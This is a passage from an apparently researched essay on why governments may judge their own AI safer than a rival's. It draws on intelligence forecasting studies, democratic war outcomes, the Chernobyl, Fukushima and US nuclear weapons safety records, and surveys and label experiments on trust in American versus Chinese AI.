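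Mandel and Barnes attribute this result to accountability. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to the managers who reviewed them, and they usually consulted other experts and officials too. An analyst who has to explain a 95 percent forecast to a sceptical manager may prefer to say 75 percent. Mandel and Barnes's second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

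Accountability may not explain the whole difference from Friedman's results. The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts about regions they knew well, while Friedman's officials answered questions he chose, from Saudi oil exports to the number of Syrian refugees, so the two groups' Brier scores are not directly comparable. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous, which could have made the analysts look more accurate. But when Mandel and Barnes added these forecasts back and scored them as partly right, partly wrong or unknown, the Brier score rose only to 0.090.

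American intelligence agencies have a more mixed record. Friedman cites a study of 99 forecasts by American analysts, who were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. In the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2022) checked 199 American judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, about which countries intended to get nuclear weapons. He converted the agencies' wording into probabilities and compared these with what the countries did.

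| Chance the agencies gave | Correct in 1957–58 | Correct in 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 35 percent of 17 judgements | 76 percent of 33 judgements |
| Certain | 43 percent of 14 judgements | 94 percent of 31 judgements |

The early estimates were extremely overconfident, and most of their errors were false alarms. Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany were each wrongly judged to have nuclear ambitions at least twice. All were American allies except Sweden, which was neutral, so hostility towards a rival can't explain the mistakes. A tendency to answer yes when asked whether a country will want the bomb fits them better.

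Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures, but most of the early forecasts looked up to ten years ahead, so events could have proved few of them wrong by 1960. Spy satellites don't explain the improvement well, since they arrived in 1959 and mostly photographed other countries. Nor does staff turnover, since the board that supervised the estimates had the same share of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958. The improvement was greatest for countries the agencies had made priority targets in 1958, where the Brier score fell from 0.520 to 0.065. The agencies may therefore have improved mainly because they collected more information.

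Officials would find it harder to learn in this way about superintelligence, because the first clear failure might be a catastrophe. Intelligence agencies also mostly assess other countries. The Canadian unit assesses foreign developments, so it could be excellent at judging whether China's AI was likely to escape control without ever asking the same question about AI at home. An agency like this would check only two of the four claims that make up the asymmetric AI belief, the two about the rival.

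Careful review can fail, as it did with the aluminium tubes, and leaders don't always ask for it. Friedman cites historical research finding that senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. They assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country once Saddam fell. Even when good analysts work for them, such leaders may resemble Friedman's survey respondents more than the Canadian analysts.

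### What committees add

Mandel and Barnes believe that consultation helped the analysts they studied, and they cite a forecasting tournament in which working in teams improved accuracy. But in experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, discussion did not remove the hawkish biases, whether the group had a hierarchy or its members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

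The tournament and the experiments tested different things. A forecaster who has overlooked a fact can learn it from a colleague. But if everyone in the group tends to gamble to avoid a loss, or to distrust any offer from a rival, discussion may give no one a reason to change their mind.

Committees may also be slow to notice that a rival has changed. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two co-authors asked individuals and groups to judge how determined an adversary was. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less when they received new information. This could be a problem in a perceptual dilemma, where Plous hoped a country could win its rival's trust by showing restraint. A committee that had already decided the rival was determined to win might dismiss the gesture.

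Who advises a president matters too. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Kertzer and three other political scientists studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for how hawkish the president was. A president who appoints mainly people who fear China's AI should therefore expect to hear more arguments for racing, whatever the evidence. The study doesn't show that the hawks were mistaken.

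### Comparing elites with the public

Many studies of leaders' biases use ordinary people as participants, because leaders are busy and there are few of them. To find out how misleading this is, Kertzer, in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), collected experiments that had been run on both the public and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how the two groups responded to 162 experimental treatments, which are changes to what participants read or saw. The responses differed significantly for only 19 treatments, or 12 percent, after he corrected for the differences expected by chance in so many comparisons.

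*Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found a weakness in this evidence for using the public as a stand-in for leaders. Most of the treatments had no clear effect on either group. Only 28 significantly changed the public's answers, and only 30 significantly changed the elites'. If a treatment changes neither group's answers, the two will look alike even if they think very differently. Among the 30 that did affect elites, the public responded significantly differently in 63 percent of cases.

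That figure probably exaggerates the gap. Many of the elite samples were small, and in a small sample an effect is more likely to reach statistical significance if chance has inflated it. An inflated effect among elites will look different from the public's response. This resembles the strategist's curse, in which leaders choose the plans they have overrated. The true share may well lie between 12 and 63 percent, but nobody can narrow that range much without more experiments that clearly affect people.

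Kertzer found that foreign policy elites and the public hold similar views once demographic differences are taken into account. Guntermann and Lenz found better support for this among participants who had received no treatment, where the elites' and the public's answers had a correlation of 0.87. This is evidence that elites think like other people from similar backgrounds, though their agreement doesn't show that their views are correct.

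Elites also make mistakes of their own. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. They seem to have relied on a stereotype of ordinary Americans that their expertise in foreign affairs had not corrected.

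None of these comparisons measures whether elites judge their own country too favorably relative to a rival. Plous's survey of senators comes closer because it covered the motives of both superpowers.

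## How well democracies and autocracies have judged their own safety

The Canadian intelligence analysts may have forecast well because sceptical managers reviewed their work. Defenders of democracy similarly argue that a government should discover more of its mistakes before they do much harm if newspapers, courts and opposition parties can challenge it. If so, democracies should choose their wars better than autocracies do and be more realistic about the dangers of their own technology.

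### Do democracies choose their wars better?

In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Reiter and Stam found that democracies win about 80 percent of the wars they fight. They give two reasons. Elected leaders know they could lose their jobs if they lose a war, so they start only wars they are likely to win. Democratic societies also encourage individual initiative, which makes their soldiers better.

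Only the first reason, that democracies choose their wars more carefully, concerns how well governments judge their own strength. Reiter and Stam's paper *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (1998) explains how to separate the two. If democracies fight better, they should win more often whether they attack or are attacked. If they choose more carefully, because their leaders fear the voters or open debate gives them better information, the advantage should appear only in the wars they start. Reiter and Stam's book concludes that both reasons matter.

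But a government can win most of its wars and still overestimate its chances. Suppose one government attacks only when it thinks it has a 95 percent chance of winning, and wins 80 percent of its wars. Another attacks when it puts its chance at 60 percent, and wins 60 percent. The first wins more often but is overconfident, because it wins less often than it expects. Democratic leaders may just demand better odds before they fight. That would make them safer to trust with an army, but it wouldn't make their estimates more accurate.

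In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, Downes (2009) reanalysed the data and doubts that democracies have any advantage. Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw. If a country has won eight wars, lost two and drawn three, it has won 80 percent of the wars that had a winner but only 62 percent of all its wars. Autocracies have draws too, so including them doesn't automatically hurt democracies more. Downes also separated countries that joined a war late from the original targets. After these changes, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Reiter and Stam replied later that year in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War*. Democracies have started few wars, so the result depends heavily on how researchers classify a handful of them.

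Vietnam is one of the omitted draws. Downes found that top American officials expected escalation to lead to a long and costly stalemate. President Lyndon Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he thought that pulling out would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme. If Downes is right, overconfidence is a poor explanation for that decision. Johnson's fear of the voters contributed to it, although such fear is supposed to keep elected leaders out of bad wars.

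### Bad news in Baghdad, Moscow and Washington

A victory can hide a serious misjudgement. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had, and its troops then spent years fighting an insurgency that its leaders had not expected. Yet because American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, a count of wins and losses would make the invasion look well chosen.

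Saddam Hussein misjudged the same war even more badly. American military researchers who questioned captured Iraqi leaders learned that he had expected France and Russia to prevent an invasion, and that his subordinates had lied to him about the condition of his army. They had good reason to lie, since he had punished people who brought him bad news, sometimes with death.

Vladimir Putin may have had a similar problem before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Three days beforehand, he questioned the members of his security council one by one on television and berated the head of foreign intelligence for a hesitant answer. Officials who have seen a colleague treated that way are unlikely to volunteer doubts about a war plan. But fear may not fully explain why Putin overrated his army, because foreigners overrated it too, as they had in 1904. General Mark Milley, the most senior American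 officer, had no reason to flatter Putin, yet he reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

In Washington, the doubts did reach the leadership. The State Department's intelligence bureau was not persuaded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. In February 2003 the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that occupying Iraq might take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". American leaders still made the mistake, although their institutions gave them a much better chance of avoiding it than Saddam's gave him.

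The countries differed more in what happened afterwards. In 2004 American inspectors reported that Iraq had had no stockpiles of banned weapons, and a Senate committee and a presidential commission published long accounts of how the intelligence agencies had gone wrong. Within two weeks of invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Still, American voters re-elected President George W. Bush in November 2004, so he escaped the punishment that, according to Reiter and Stam, makes elected leaders careful.

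### Chernobyl

A government's belief that accident risk from its own AI is low is more like a judgment about its nuclear reactors than a judgment about a war. To assess a reactor, it has to judge its own engineers and machines, but in a war it also has to judge its enemy.

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing its backup power supply when one of the reactors exploded. Three years earlier, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had written that the design of this type of reactor made a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 "practically impossible". The Soviet authorities often repeated that view, according to the sociologist John Downer's *Disowning Fukushima* (2013).

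The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) describes two serious flaws in the reactor. In some conditions, when more of its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up, which made still more steam. The rods meant to stop the reaction, which took 18 seconds to insert fully, could also briefly speed it up. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators had pulled a rod all the way out, there was water beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when the rod came back down and the graphite displaced the water, the power at the bottom of the reactor rose before it fell.

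Soviet engineers knew about the problem with the rods, which staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and said that he would change the design, but he didn't. He also planned to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but nobody imposed the restrictions, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Many people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur, but almost exactly those conditions occurred at Chernobyl.

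An accident at a reactor near Leningrad in 1975 had been another warning, but Chernobyl's operators did not know what had happened there or why. The Soviet nuclear regulator was not independent and could not resist pressure to produce electricity. Secrecy and weak oversight thus kept the warnings from the operators, which fits the argument for open institutions.

The first official explanation was misleading too. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the accident on an unlikely series of rule violations by the operators. They didn't mention the flaw in the rods, yet reports to the Soviet government's commission had identified design defects by early June. The IAEA's international advisers found the account plausible and didn't look for alternatives. Analysts elsewhere had trouble reproducing the power surge from the Soviet data, and some in the West suggested that the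 rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

In 1991 a Soviet state commission detailed the design flaws of the Chernobyl reactor, and the IAEA's advisers revised their own conclusions the next year. They found that some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule, though they still criticised the operators for improvising when the test went wrong. The commission did its work after Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed censorship, which is some evidence that openness improves inquiries even within one country. But Soviet engineers had started to develop safety measures for the remaining reactors immediately after the accident, while the government was still misleading the public about the design.

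### Fukushima

Japan had elections, independent courts and a free press, and it too was unprepared for a severe accident. In March 2011 a tsunami about 49 feet high struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station and swept away backup generators that stood 33 feet above the sea. Three reactors melted down. According to Downer, the emergency plans of the plant's owner, TEPCO, didn't mention cooling a reactor with seawater, its radiation meters couldn't display the levels a disaster would produce, and workers had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges.

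Yet TEPCO and the regulator had known since at least 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The regulator knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not order it to. It also failed to pass on precautions that American regulators had introduced after the attacks of September 2001, which might have prevented the accident.

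The commission called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission found "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the industry it was supposed to control. Experts outside the industry were free under Japanese law to warn about earthquakes and tsunamis in the area, and did so repeatedly, but the warnings failed because the officials who could have acted on them had little wish to.

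Japan investigated the Fukushima accident much better than it had prepared for it. The parliamentary commission had ten members, including a seismologist, two doctors and a local resident. It held 900 hours of hearings and published its findings less than 16 months after the accident. It mostly blamed organisations and rules rather than the competence of individuals. By contrast, after Chernobyl, Soviet courts sent the plant's director and five others to prison.

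### American nuclear weapons

In 1958 a military officer told President Dwight Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion from a new type of bomb "approaches zero". The new bombs had their nuclear material permanently sealed inside, whereas crews inserted it into older bombs only when arming them. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) contrasts the officer's briefing with a secret 1959 study by Sandia, a government weapons laboratory. The study described safety as a matter of "playing percentages", because the armed forces wanted weapons that were ready for immediate use.

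In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The break-up pulled out safety pins and began the arming sequence in both. A switch still set to "safe" prevented the first bomb from exploding, but the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. The second bomb's impact with the ground turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts the bomb needed to explode.

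The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that accidents like this come from the way large organisations work. In *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter revised from a 1994 article, he treats the United States as a hard test of his theory because it has a professional military under strong civilian control. If American forces hid their mistakes and failed to learn from them, he expects other countries' forces to do worse.

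Sagan finds that the American armed forces hid safety failures. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, officers at an air force base in Montana rigged their nuclear missiles so that they could launch them without authorisation. After the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. In the same month as the crisis, a radar operator inserted a test tape that simulated an attack, and the air defence command heard that a nuclear missile was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The armed forces changed none of the relevant procedures and repeated many of the risky operations during a nuclear alert in 1973.

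Sagan thinks blame is part of the reason. After an accident, senior officers would rather blame the operator, because firing someone is easier than changing a procedure and keeps the blame off them. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting mistakes. In *On the Brink*, a book review for The American Scholar, he gives the example of a 1980 missile explosion near Damascus, Arkansas. A repairman had dropped a socket, which pierced the missile's fuel tank. David Livingston, a mechanic, went in to help stop the leak, turned on a fan that ignited the vapour, and died of his injuries. The air force said nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan, but his partner disputed this. The secretary of the air force told reporters that the missile was "perfectly safe" to operate.

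The weapons did become safer, but slowly. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not predict how likely the weapons were to explode in some kinds of accident. Senior officials decided that since no bomb had ever gone off by accident, they could do more studies and improve safety gradually. This was weak reasoning, like the belief that nuclear deterrence will never fail because it has not failed so far. Sandia's engineers kept pressing, and in 1979 the Defense Department accepted, in principle, their advice to modify or retire the most worrying weapons.

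Democracy had a limited part in this correction. Voters and newspapers could do little, because most of the evidence was secret. Sandia's engineers had to persuade officials inside the government, often against opposition from the air force. The public could sometimes help when an accident was impossible to hide. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the day after one crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 and contaminated the area. But Sagan found that the air force kept planning to fly such bombers over the Thule base in future crises.

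The Soviet Union was more cautious than the United States in one respect. American presidents gave some generals and admirals authority in advance to launch nuclear weapons in certain conditions. Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders avoided doing this because they wanted to keep control at the top. This supports the argument that rulers intent on keeping power will guard a dangerous technology closely. But during the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorised some of his officers to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. Sagan also reports that political leaders in India, which he calls very democratic, do not thoroughly supervise their country's nuclear weapons complex. Independent checks on the people in charge of the weapons may therefore matter more than elections.

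### Explaining away foreign accidents

Countries can also learn from other countries' accidents, if they accept that the same thing might happen to them. Many Western officials called Chernobyl "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". According to Nuclear Engineering International, they pointed out that their own reactors had a different design and repeated the Soviet claim that the operators were to blame. Blaming the operators suited both sides, because it protected the reputation of Soviet engineering and of nuclear power elsewhere.

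Reactions to Fukushima were similar. The Ferret, a Scottish news site, reports that Britain's business department emailed nuclear companies two days after the disaster. In one internal email that Downer quotes, a civil servant wrote that the government needed to show the events were "all part of the safety processes of this 1960's reactor".

Downer studied how people defended official estimates of nuclear risk after Fukushima, and he found four arguments.

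| Defence | Example after Fukushima | Downer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate did not fail | The tsunami was bigger than any the plant was designed to survive | Deciding how big a tsunami to plan for is part of estimating the risk |
| The failure isn't relevant here | It was an old plant with lax Japanese regulators | An American company designed the reactors, and 23 of the same type were running in the United States |
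| People broke the rules | TEPCO had covered up safety violations for years | People break rules everywhere, so estimates should allow for it |
| Experts have found and fixed the problem | American and European regulators reviewed their plants | Fixing known errors does not reveal the unknown ones |

The second defence most resembles national overconfidence, but it isn't always wrong. Chernobyl's reactor had no secondary containment structure, and its power could surge in a way that most Western reactors are designed to prevent, so Western engineers were right that they were unlikely to have that accident. Germany, Italy and Switzerland also didn't explain Fukushima away, and cancelled planned nuclear power stations.

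A country's reasons for thinking a foreign accident could not happen at home are more credible if people gave them before the accident. After Chernobyl, engineers outside the Soviet Union could point to real physical differences between Soviet reactors and their own. But Japan had an excellent reputation for managing complex technology until 2011, and most of the foreign experts who later called its regulators unusually lax had not said so before. American plants had some of the same weaknesses. The United States had guidelines for severe accidents but did not require operators to know them, and an audit after Fukushima found that plants had largely neglected them.

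The worldwide accident record is another check. Before 2011, experts often put the chance of a severe accident at one in 100,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 400 reactors running for 40 years would have 0.16 severe accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would be less than one in a thousand. Yet Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened. Anyone who defends the old figure has to set aside at least some of these accidents as irrelevant, though risk estimates vary between reactors and modern ones may be much safer than those three.

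A country that ignores foreign accidents has very little evidence about how safe its own reactors are. Even if the true risk were 20 times the official figure, a country with 40 reactors would have a 73 percent chance of running them for 40 years without a severe accident. Its officials could sincerely believe that this record proved their reactors were safe, and officials in several other countries could believe the same about theirs. If one of these countries then had an accident, the others could dismiss it as a special case.

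Downer goes further and argues that nobody can reliably calculate such small risks, because serious accidents often have causes that no one had thought of. This is a good reason to distrust any government that claims its reactors are almost perfectly safe. But one country's reactors could still be much safer than another's, even if both countries exaggerate how safe they are.

### Better judgement or better inquiries

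In the Soviet Union, and also in two democracies, Japan and the United States, people inside the system knew about a serious weakness years before their superiors dealt with it. The superiors delayed for similar reasons in all three countries. They thought an accident was too unlikely to worry about, and fixing the weakness would have reduced electricity production or military readiness.

However, we can't conclude from these cases that regime type makes no difference to how well countries judge their own safety. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each receive 100 serious warnings, and every warning they ignore leads to an accident. If the democracy acts on 90 and the autocracy on 50, the democracy has 10 accidents and the autocracy has 50. A historian who studies one accident from each country will find an ignored warning both times and may decide that the two countries are equally careless.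 The cases are evidence against the claim that open institutions reliably correct self-deception, but they don't show whether open institutions correct it more often than closed ones do.

There is a little evidence that democracies act on safety warnings more often than autocracies do. The IAEA credits the United States with far-reaching changes after the Three Mile Island accident and says that the Soviet Union had not acted on the accident's lessons by 1986. Other differences could also explain this, since the Soviet Union was poorer and learning from an accident at home is easier than learning from one abroad. A fairer test would take a large sample of warnings, including those that never led to an accident, and compare how often each kind of government acted on them.

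The evidence that openness improves inquiries is stronger, provided that investigators can see the relevant information. Japan's parliament published its account of Fukushima less than 16 months after the accident, while the Soviet commission's account of Chernobyl came out only after about five years, once the political climate had changed. But the American government kept Sandia's 1961 analysis of the Goldsboro bombs secret until 2014, far longer than the Soviet government hid the flaw in its reactors' control rods.

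### From reactors to AI

Nuclear accidents are an imperfect guide to AI accidents. Engineers understood the physics of Chernobyl's reactor well enough to find its flaws before the accident, but AI developers often can't explain why their systems behave as they do. Reactors also run for decades with few changes, while AI companies release new models every few months, so a lesson from one model may be out of date by the time an inquiry publishes it.

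The most relevant case depends on who builds the AI. A company that sells AI under a regulator eager for the industry to grow is in much the same position as TEPCO. If a government takes over the most advanced systems and classifies them, the history of American nuclear weapons is a better guide. The public scrutiny that is supposed to make democratic AI safer would then mostly disappear.

Democracies most clearly have an advantage in honest inquiry after a disaster. That would help much less if nobody could recover from the first serious AI accident than if smaller accidents came first. American and Chinese companies train their models in similar ways, so an accident in one country could reveal a flaw that the other country's systems share. A government that dismissed the accident as the other country's problem would be ignoring some of the best evidence it had about its own AI.

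## How a national label changes trust in an AI system

The Western officials who called Chernobyl "a Soviet accident" were judging a reactor partly by its nationality. People may judge AI systems the same way, since very few can test one themselves. The most direct evidence comes from surveys of whom people trust with AI and a few experiments in which researchers gave the same system different national labels.

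### Whom people trust with AI

*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compared 25 countries. In the median country, 55 percent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share ranged from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports the same survey's results for three foreign regulators.

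| Regulator | Median share who trust it | Median share who don't | Americans who trust it | Americans who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55 percent | 32 percent | 44 percent | 47 percent |
| European Union | 53 percent | 34 percent | 43 percent | 40 percent |
| United States | 37 percent | 48 percent | 44 percent | 47 percent |
| China | 27 percent | 60 percent | 13 percent | 76 percent |

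People seem to favour their own country over the two superpowers, but loyalty doesn't explain all the results. Americans trusted the European Union about as much as they trusted the United States. Around four in ten Greeks trusted the EU, nearly twice as many as trusted Greece. In Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, more people trusted China than distrusted it.

The question was also about regulators. Someone could trust a government to write good rules and still think its companies were building something dangerous.

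In a 2026 poll, Public First, a London consultancy, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether they trusted AI models from different countries. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted models from their own country most. Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports "net trust" in each country's models, which is the percentage of people who trust them minus the percentage who don't. Japanese models scored +22, American models +16 and Chinese models −8.

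Public First did not poll China. The list of countries in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* includes the United States and Japan, so Americans and Japanese could rate their own countries' models, but Chinese people could not. Leaving out China probably didn't determine the ranking. If the scores are simple averages of the 15 countries, and Chinese respondents would have given their own models +60 and American ones −40, adding China would have moved the Chinese score to about −4 and the American score to about +12.5. The gap would have narrowed from 24 points to about 16.

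It is less clear what people meant by trust. More than three-quarters said it was important to keep their data in their own country, so many may have been thinking about privacy, which has little to do with whether a system will escape its makers' control. The Next Web reports that most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

### Americans' doubts about their own government

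If national pride were enough to produce the asymmetric AI belief, Americans should think well of how their own country handles AI. Fewer than half of them do. The polling company Ipsos found even less confidence when it asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that only 31 percent of Americans did, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent, and Singapore had the highest share at 81 percent. (Ipsos did not survey Greece.)

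Americans may not think their country is ahead in AI. In June 2026, 36 percent said China was more advanced and 12 percent said the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Most of the rest thought the two were equal or weren't sure.

Public First found nearly the opposite: 51 percent of Americans put their own country ahead and 24 percent put China ahead. Pew let respondents say they weren't sure, which may explain why fewer of them picked a side. It doesn't explain why those who did chose China by three to one. The two polls differ too much for either to be a good basis for saying what Americans think about the race.

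National pride alone therefore can't explain why American leaders are so convinced that their country's AI would be safer. But people can doubt their own government and still rate it above a rival's. Americans were 31 points more likely to trust the United States than China.

Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54 percent of Republicans did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. The people who run a government presumably trust it more than its voters do, so some of their apparent trust in the nation may be trust in themselves. One could test this by asking the same officials again after their party had lost an election.

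### What Chinese users think of Chinese AI

Chinese users show a similar preference for their own country's AI. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports an early 2025 survey of 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI. Respondents rated DeepSeek, a Chinese model, only slightly above ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50 out of 5). The gap was wider for emotional trust (3.44 against 3.18), which the survey measured with statements about, for example, willingness to share feelings and ideas with the system.

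This preference depended on what people thought of their government. DeepSeek led by 0.43 points on emotional trust among those with high trust in Chinese institutions, but by only 0.09 among those with low trust. The sample was young and included many students, and the two products differ in more than their national label. Chinese users need a workaround to reach ChatGPT, which might make anyone less attached to it.

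Huang and colleagues also cite Li's parallel surveys in China and the United States, in which people trusted their own government most on the global governance of AI and the other country's least. Both publics could be right if they were judging who would look after their own interests, but they contradict each other if they were judging who would govern AI best for the world.

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports on interviews from early 2025 with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai, 17 of whom strongly preferred Chinese tools. Some of this preference was national feeling. A teacher said choosing a Chinese chatbot felt like "supporting our own team".

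Other reasons were more practical. An office worker said that if a Chinese company leaked her data she could seek protection as a citizen, but if it leaked to America she wouldn't know whom to call. A graduate student used DeepSeek for most things because she feared ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government, but she switched to ChatGPT when she wanted to complain about her university, so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer trusted ChatGPT more on politics because it named specific faults in the Chinese government, while Chinese models gave him stock answers.

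The student's choices are hard to call biased, because she distrusted each government where it could hurt her and used the system's nationality as a clue to who might be reading. Interviews with twenty people from one rich city can't establish how common this is, but they do show that people can prefer domestic AI out of pride, sensible caution or both.

### Why surveys can't separate bias from knowledge

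Two Americans could both tell a survey that they distrust Chinese AI, but for different reasons. One might have read that few Chinese companies publish safety tests, while the other might just dislike China.

Asking survey respondents more questions is of limited help in explaining their trust. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. Their general feelings about America may have influenced their judgement of its regulators, or they may have based both views on how America behaves.

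An experiment can isolate the effect of a national label by changing only the label, as Oskamp did with American and Soviet actions. If researchers assign the labels at random, the groups who see each label should differ only by chance in what they know and how they feel about China, so any difference in their judgements beyond what chance would explain comes from the label.

### The same chatbot with two passports

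*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment run in April 2026 with 403 American adults. Each participant read a paragraph about a new AI model, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one, and rated how much they trusted it. They then debated with the model for three rounds, on whether some government surveillance is necessary or on whether social media makes people stupid. Both models were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed.

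The Chinese label lowered people's trust in the model's benevolence and integrity, such as their trust that it "cares about our well-being". The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one person from each group at random, the person with the "American" model would be more trusting about 57 percent of the time. The label had no effect on trust in the model's competence.

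The label also didn't make people harder to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved an average of 10 points towards the chatbot's position, with about the same shift under both labels. No participants had a conversation without persuasion, so some of the shift might have happened anyway, but that doesn't affect the comparison between labels. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages insulted the AI or its origin, and these came from both groups in similar proportions. After the debate, the two groups' ratings of the model's objectivity did not differ significantly.

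Liu and colleagues expected the Chinese label to have more effect on people high in collective narcissism, but it did not. These people changed their minds less whichever country they thought the chatbot came from. The survey findings on collective narcissism and rival nations may therefore not apply to AI.

The pattern resembles the asymmetric AI belief, because Americans thought the "Chinese" system was just as capable but less well-meaning. It isn't clear that they were wrong. When they rated its motives, they had only one promotional paragraph about the system to go on, and a sensible person might infer from the word "Chinese" that the Chinese government could pressure the company. The researchers did not ask about benevolence again after the conversation, so we don't know whether the suspicion would have lasted once people had some experience with the system.

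Two other papers suggest that the effect of a label depends on what people think it tells them. Shen, Hu and Liang's *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) reports four studies in which consumers preferred content from a domestic AI when the subject was their own country but had no preference when it was a foreign one. They apparently believed that a domestic system would know more about their country. Consumers acting out of blind loyalty would have preferred the domestic system on every subject. The preference also weakened when an effort had been made to adapt a foreign system to the local market.

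*One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, which Edmund Cheng presented in 2026, gives nationalism a larger role. Its first study finds that people on social media judged a foreign AI system partly through stories about a domestic hardware company suffering under sanctions, while they discussed a domestic AI system in terms of breakthroughs and pride. In a second study, messages presenting technology as a national threat significantly lowered positive feelings towards the foreign system.

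In the third study, researchers attributed the same model to the home country, a rival power or an international open-source community. The open-source label provides a baseline for telling whether people rate the rival's AI lower or their own country's higher, which a comparison of the two national labels alone can't show. According to the abstract, people judge AI partly by the geopolitical identity it represents. The abstract includes no figures, so the study is better evidence that labels matter than of how much they matter.

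### A version for officials

None of these experiments tested officials, and none asked about catastrophic accidents. A suitable one would be fairly cheap. Officials would read a description of an advanced AI system, with a randomly chosen label saying that it was American or Chinese. Each would see only one label, so that the purpose of the study wasn't obvious. They would then estimate two probabilities:

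- that within five years the system will cause an accident that kills at least 100 people and that its makers did not intend;
- that within five years the people in control of it will deliberately use it to do that much harm.

A question about accidents tests bias better than one about misuse, because a description of the system can include most of what matters for accident risk. It can give test results from one named outside laboratory, past incidents, who may inspect the system and whether staff can report dangers safely. Misuse depends on what a particular government wants, and no description can cover that without revealing which government it is.

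Half the officials would get this full description, and the other half would get only a short paragraph like the one Liu and colleagues used. This would help separate bias from reasonable inference, because officials who treat the label as a clue should stop relying on it once they have the facts. The table shows three possible results, with invented averages for the accident question.

| Short description: American label, Chinese label | Full description: American label, Chinese label | Likely explanation |
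|---|---|---|
| 30 percent, 30 percent | 30 percent, 31 percent | The label has little effect |
| 25 percent, 40 percent | 30 percent, 31 percent | Officials used the label to guess at missing facts |
| 25 percent, 40 percent | 24 percent, 38 percent | Bias, or something relevant that the description left out |

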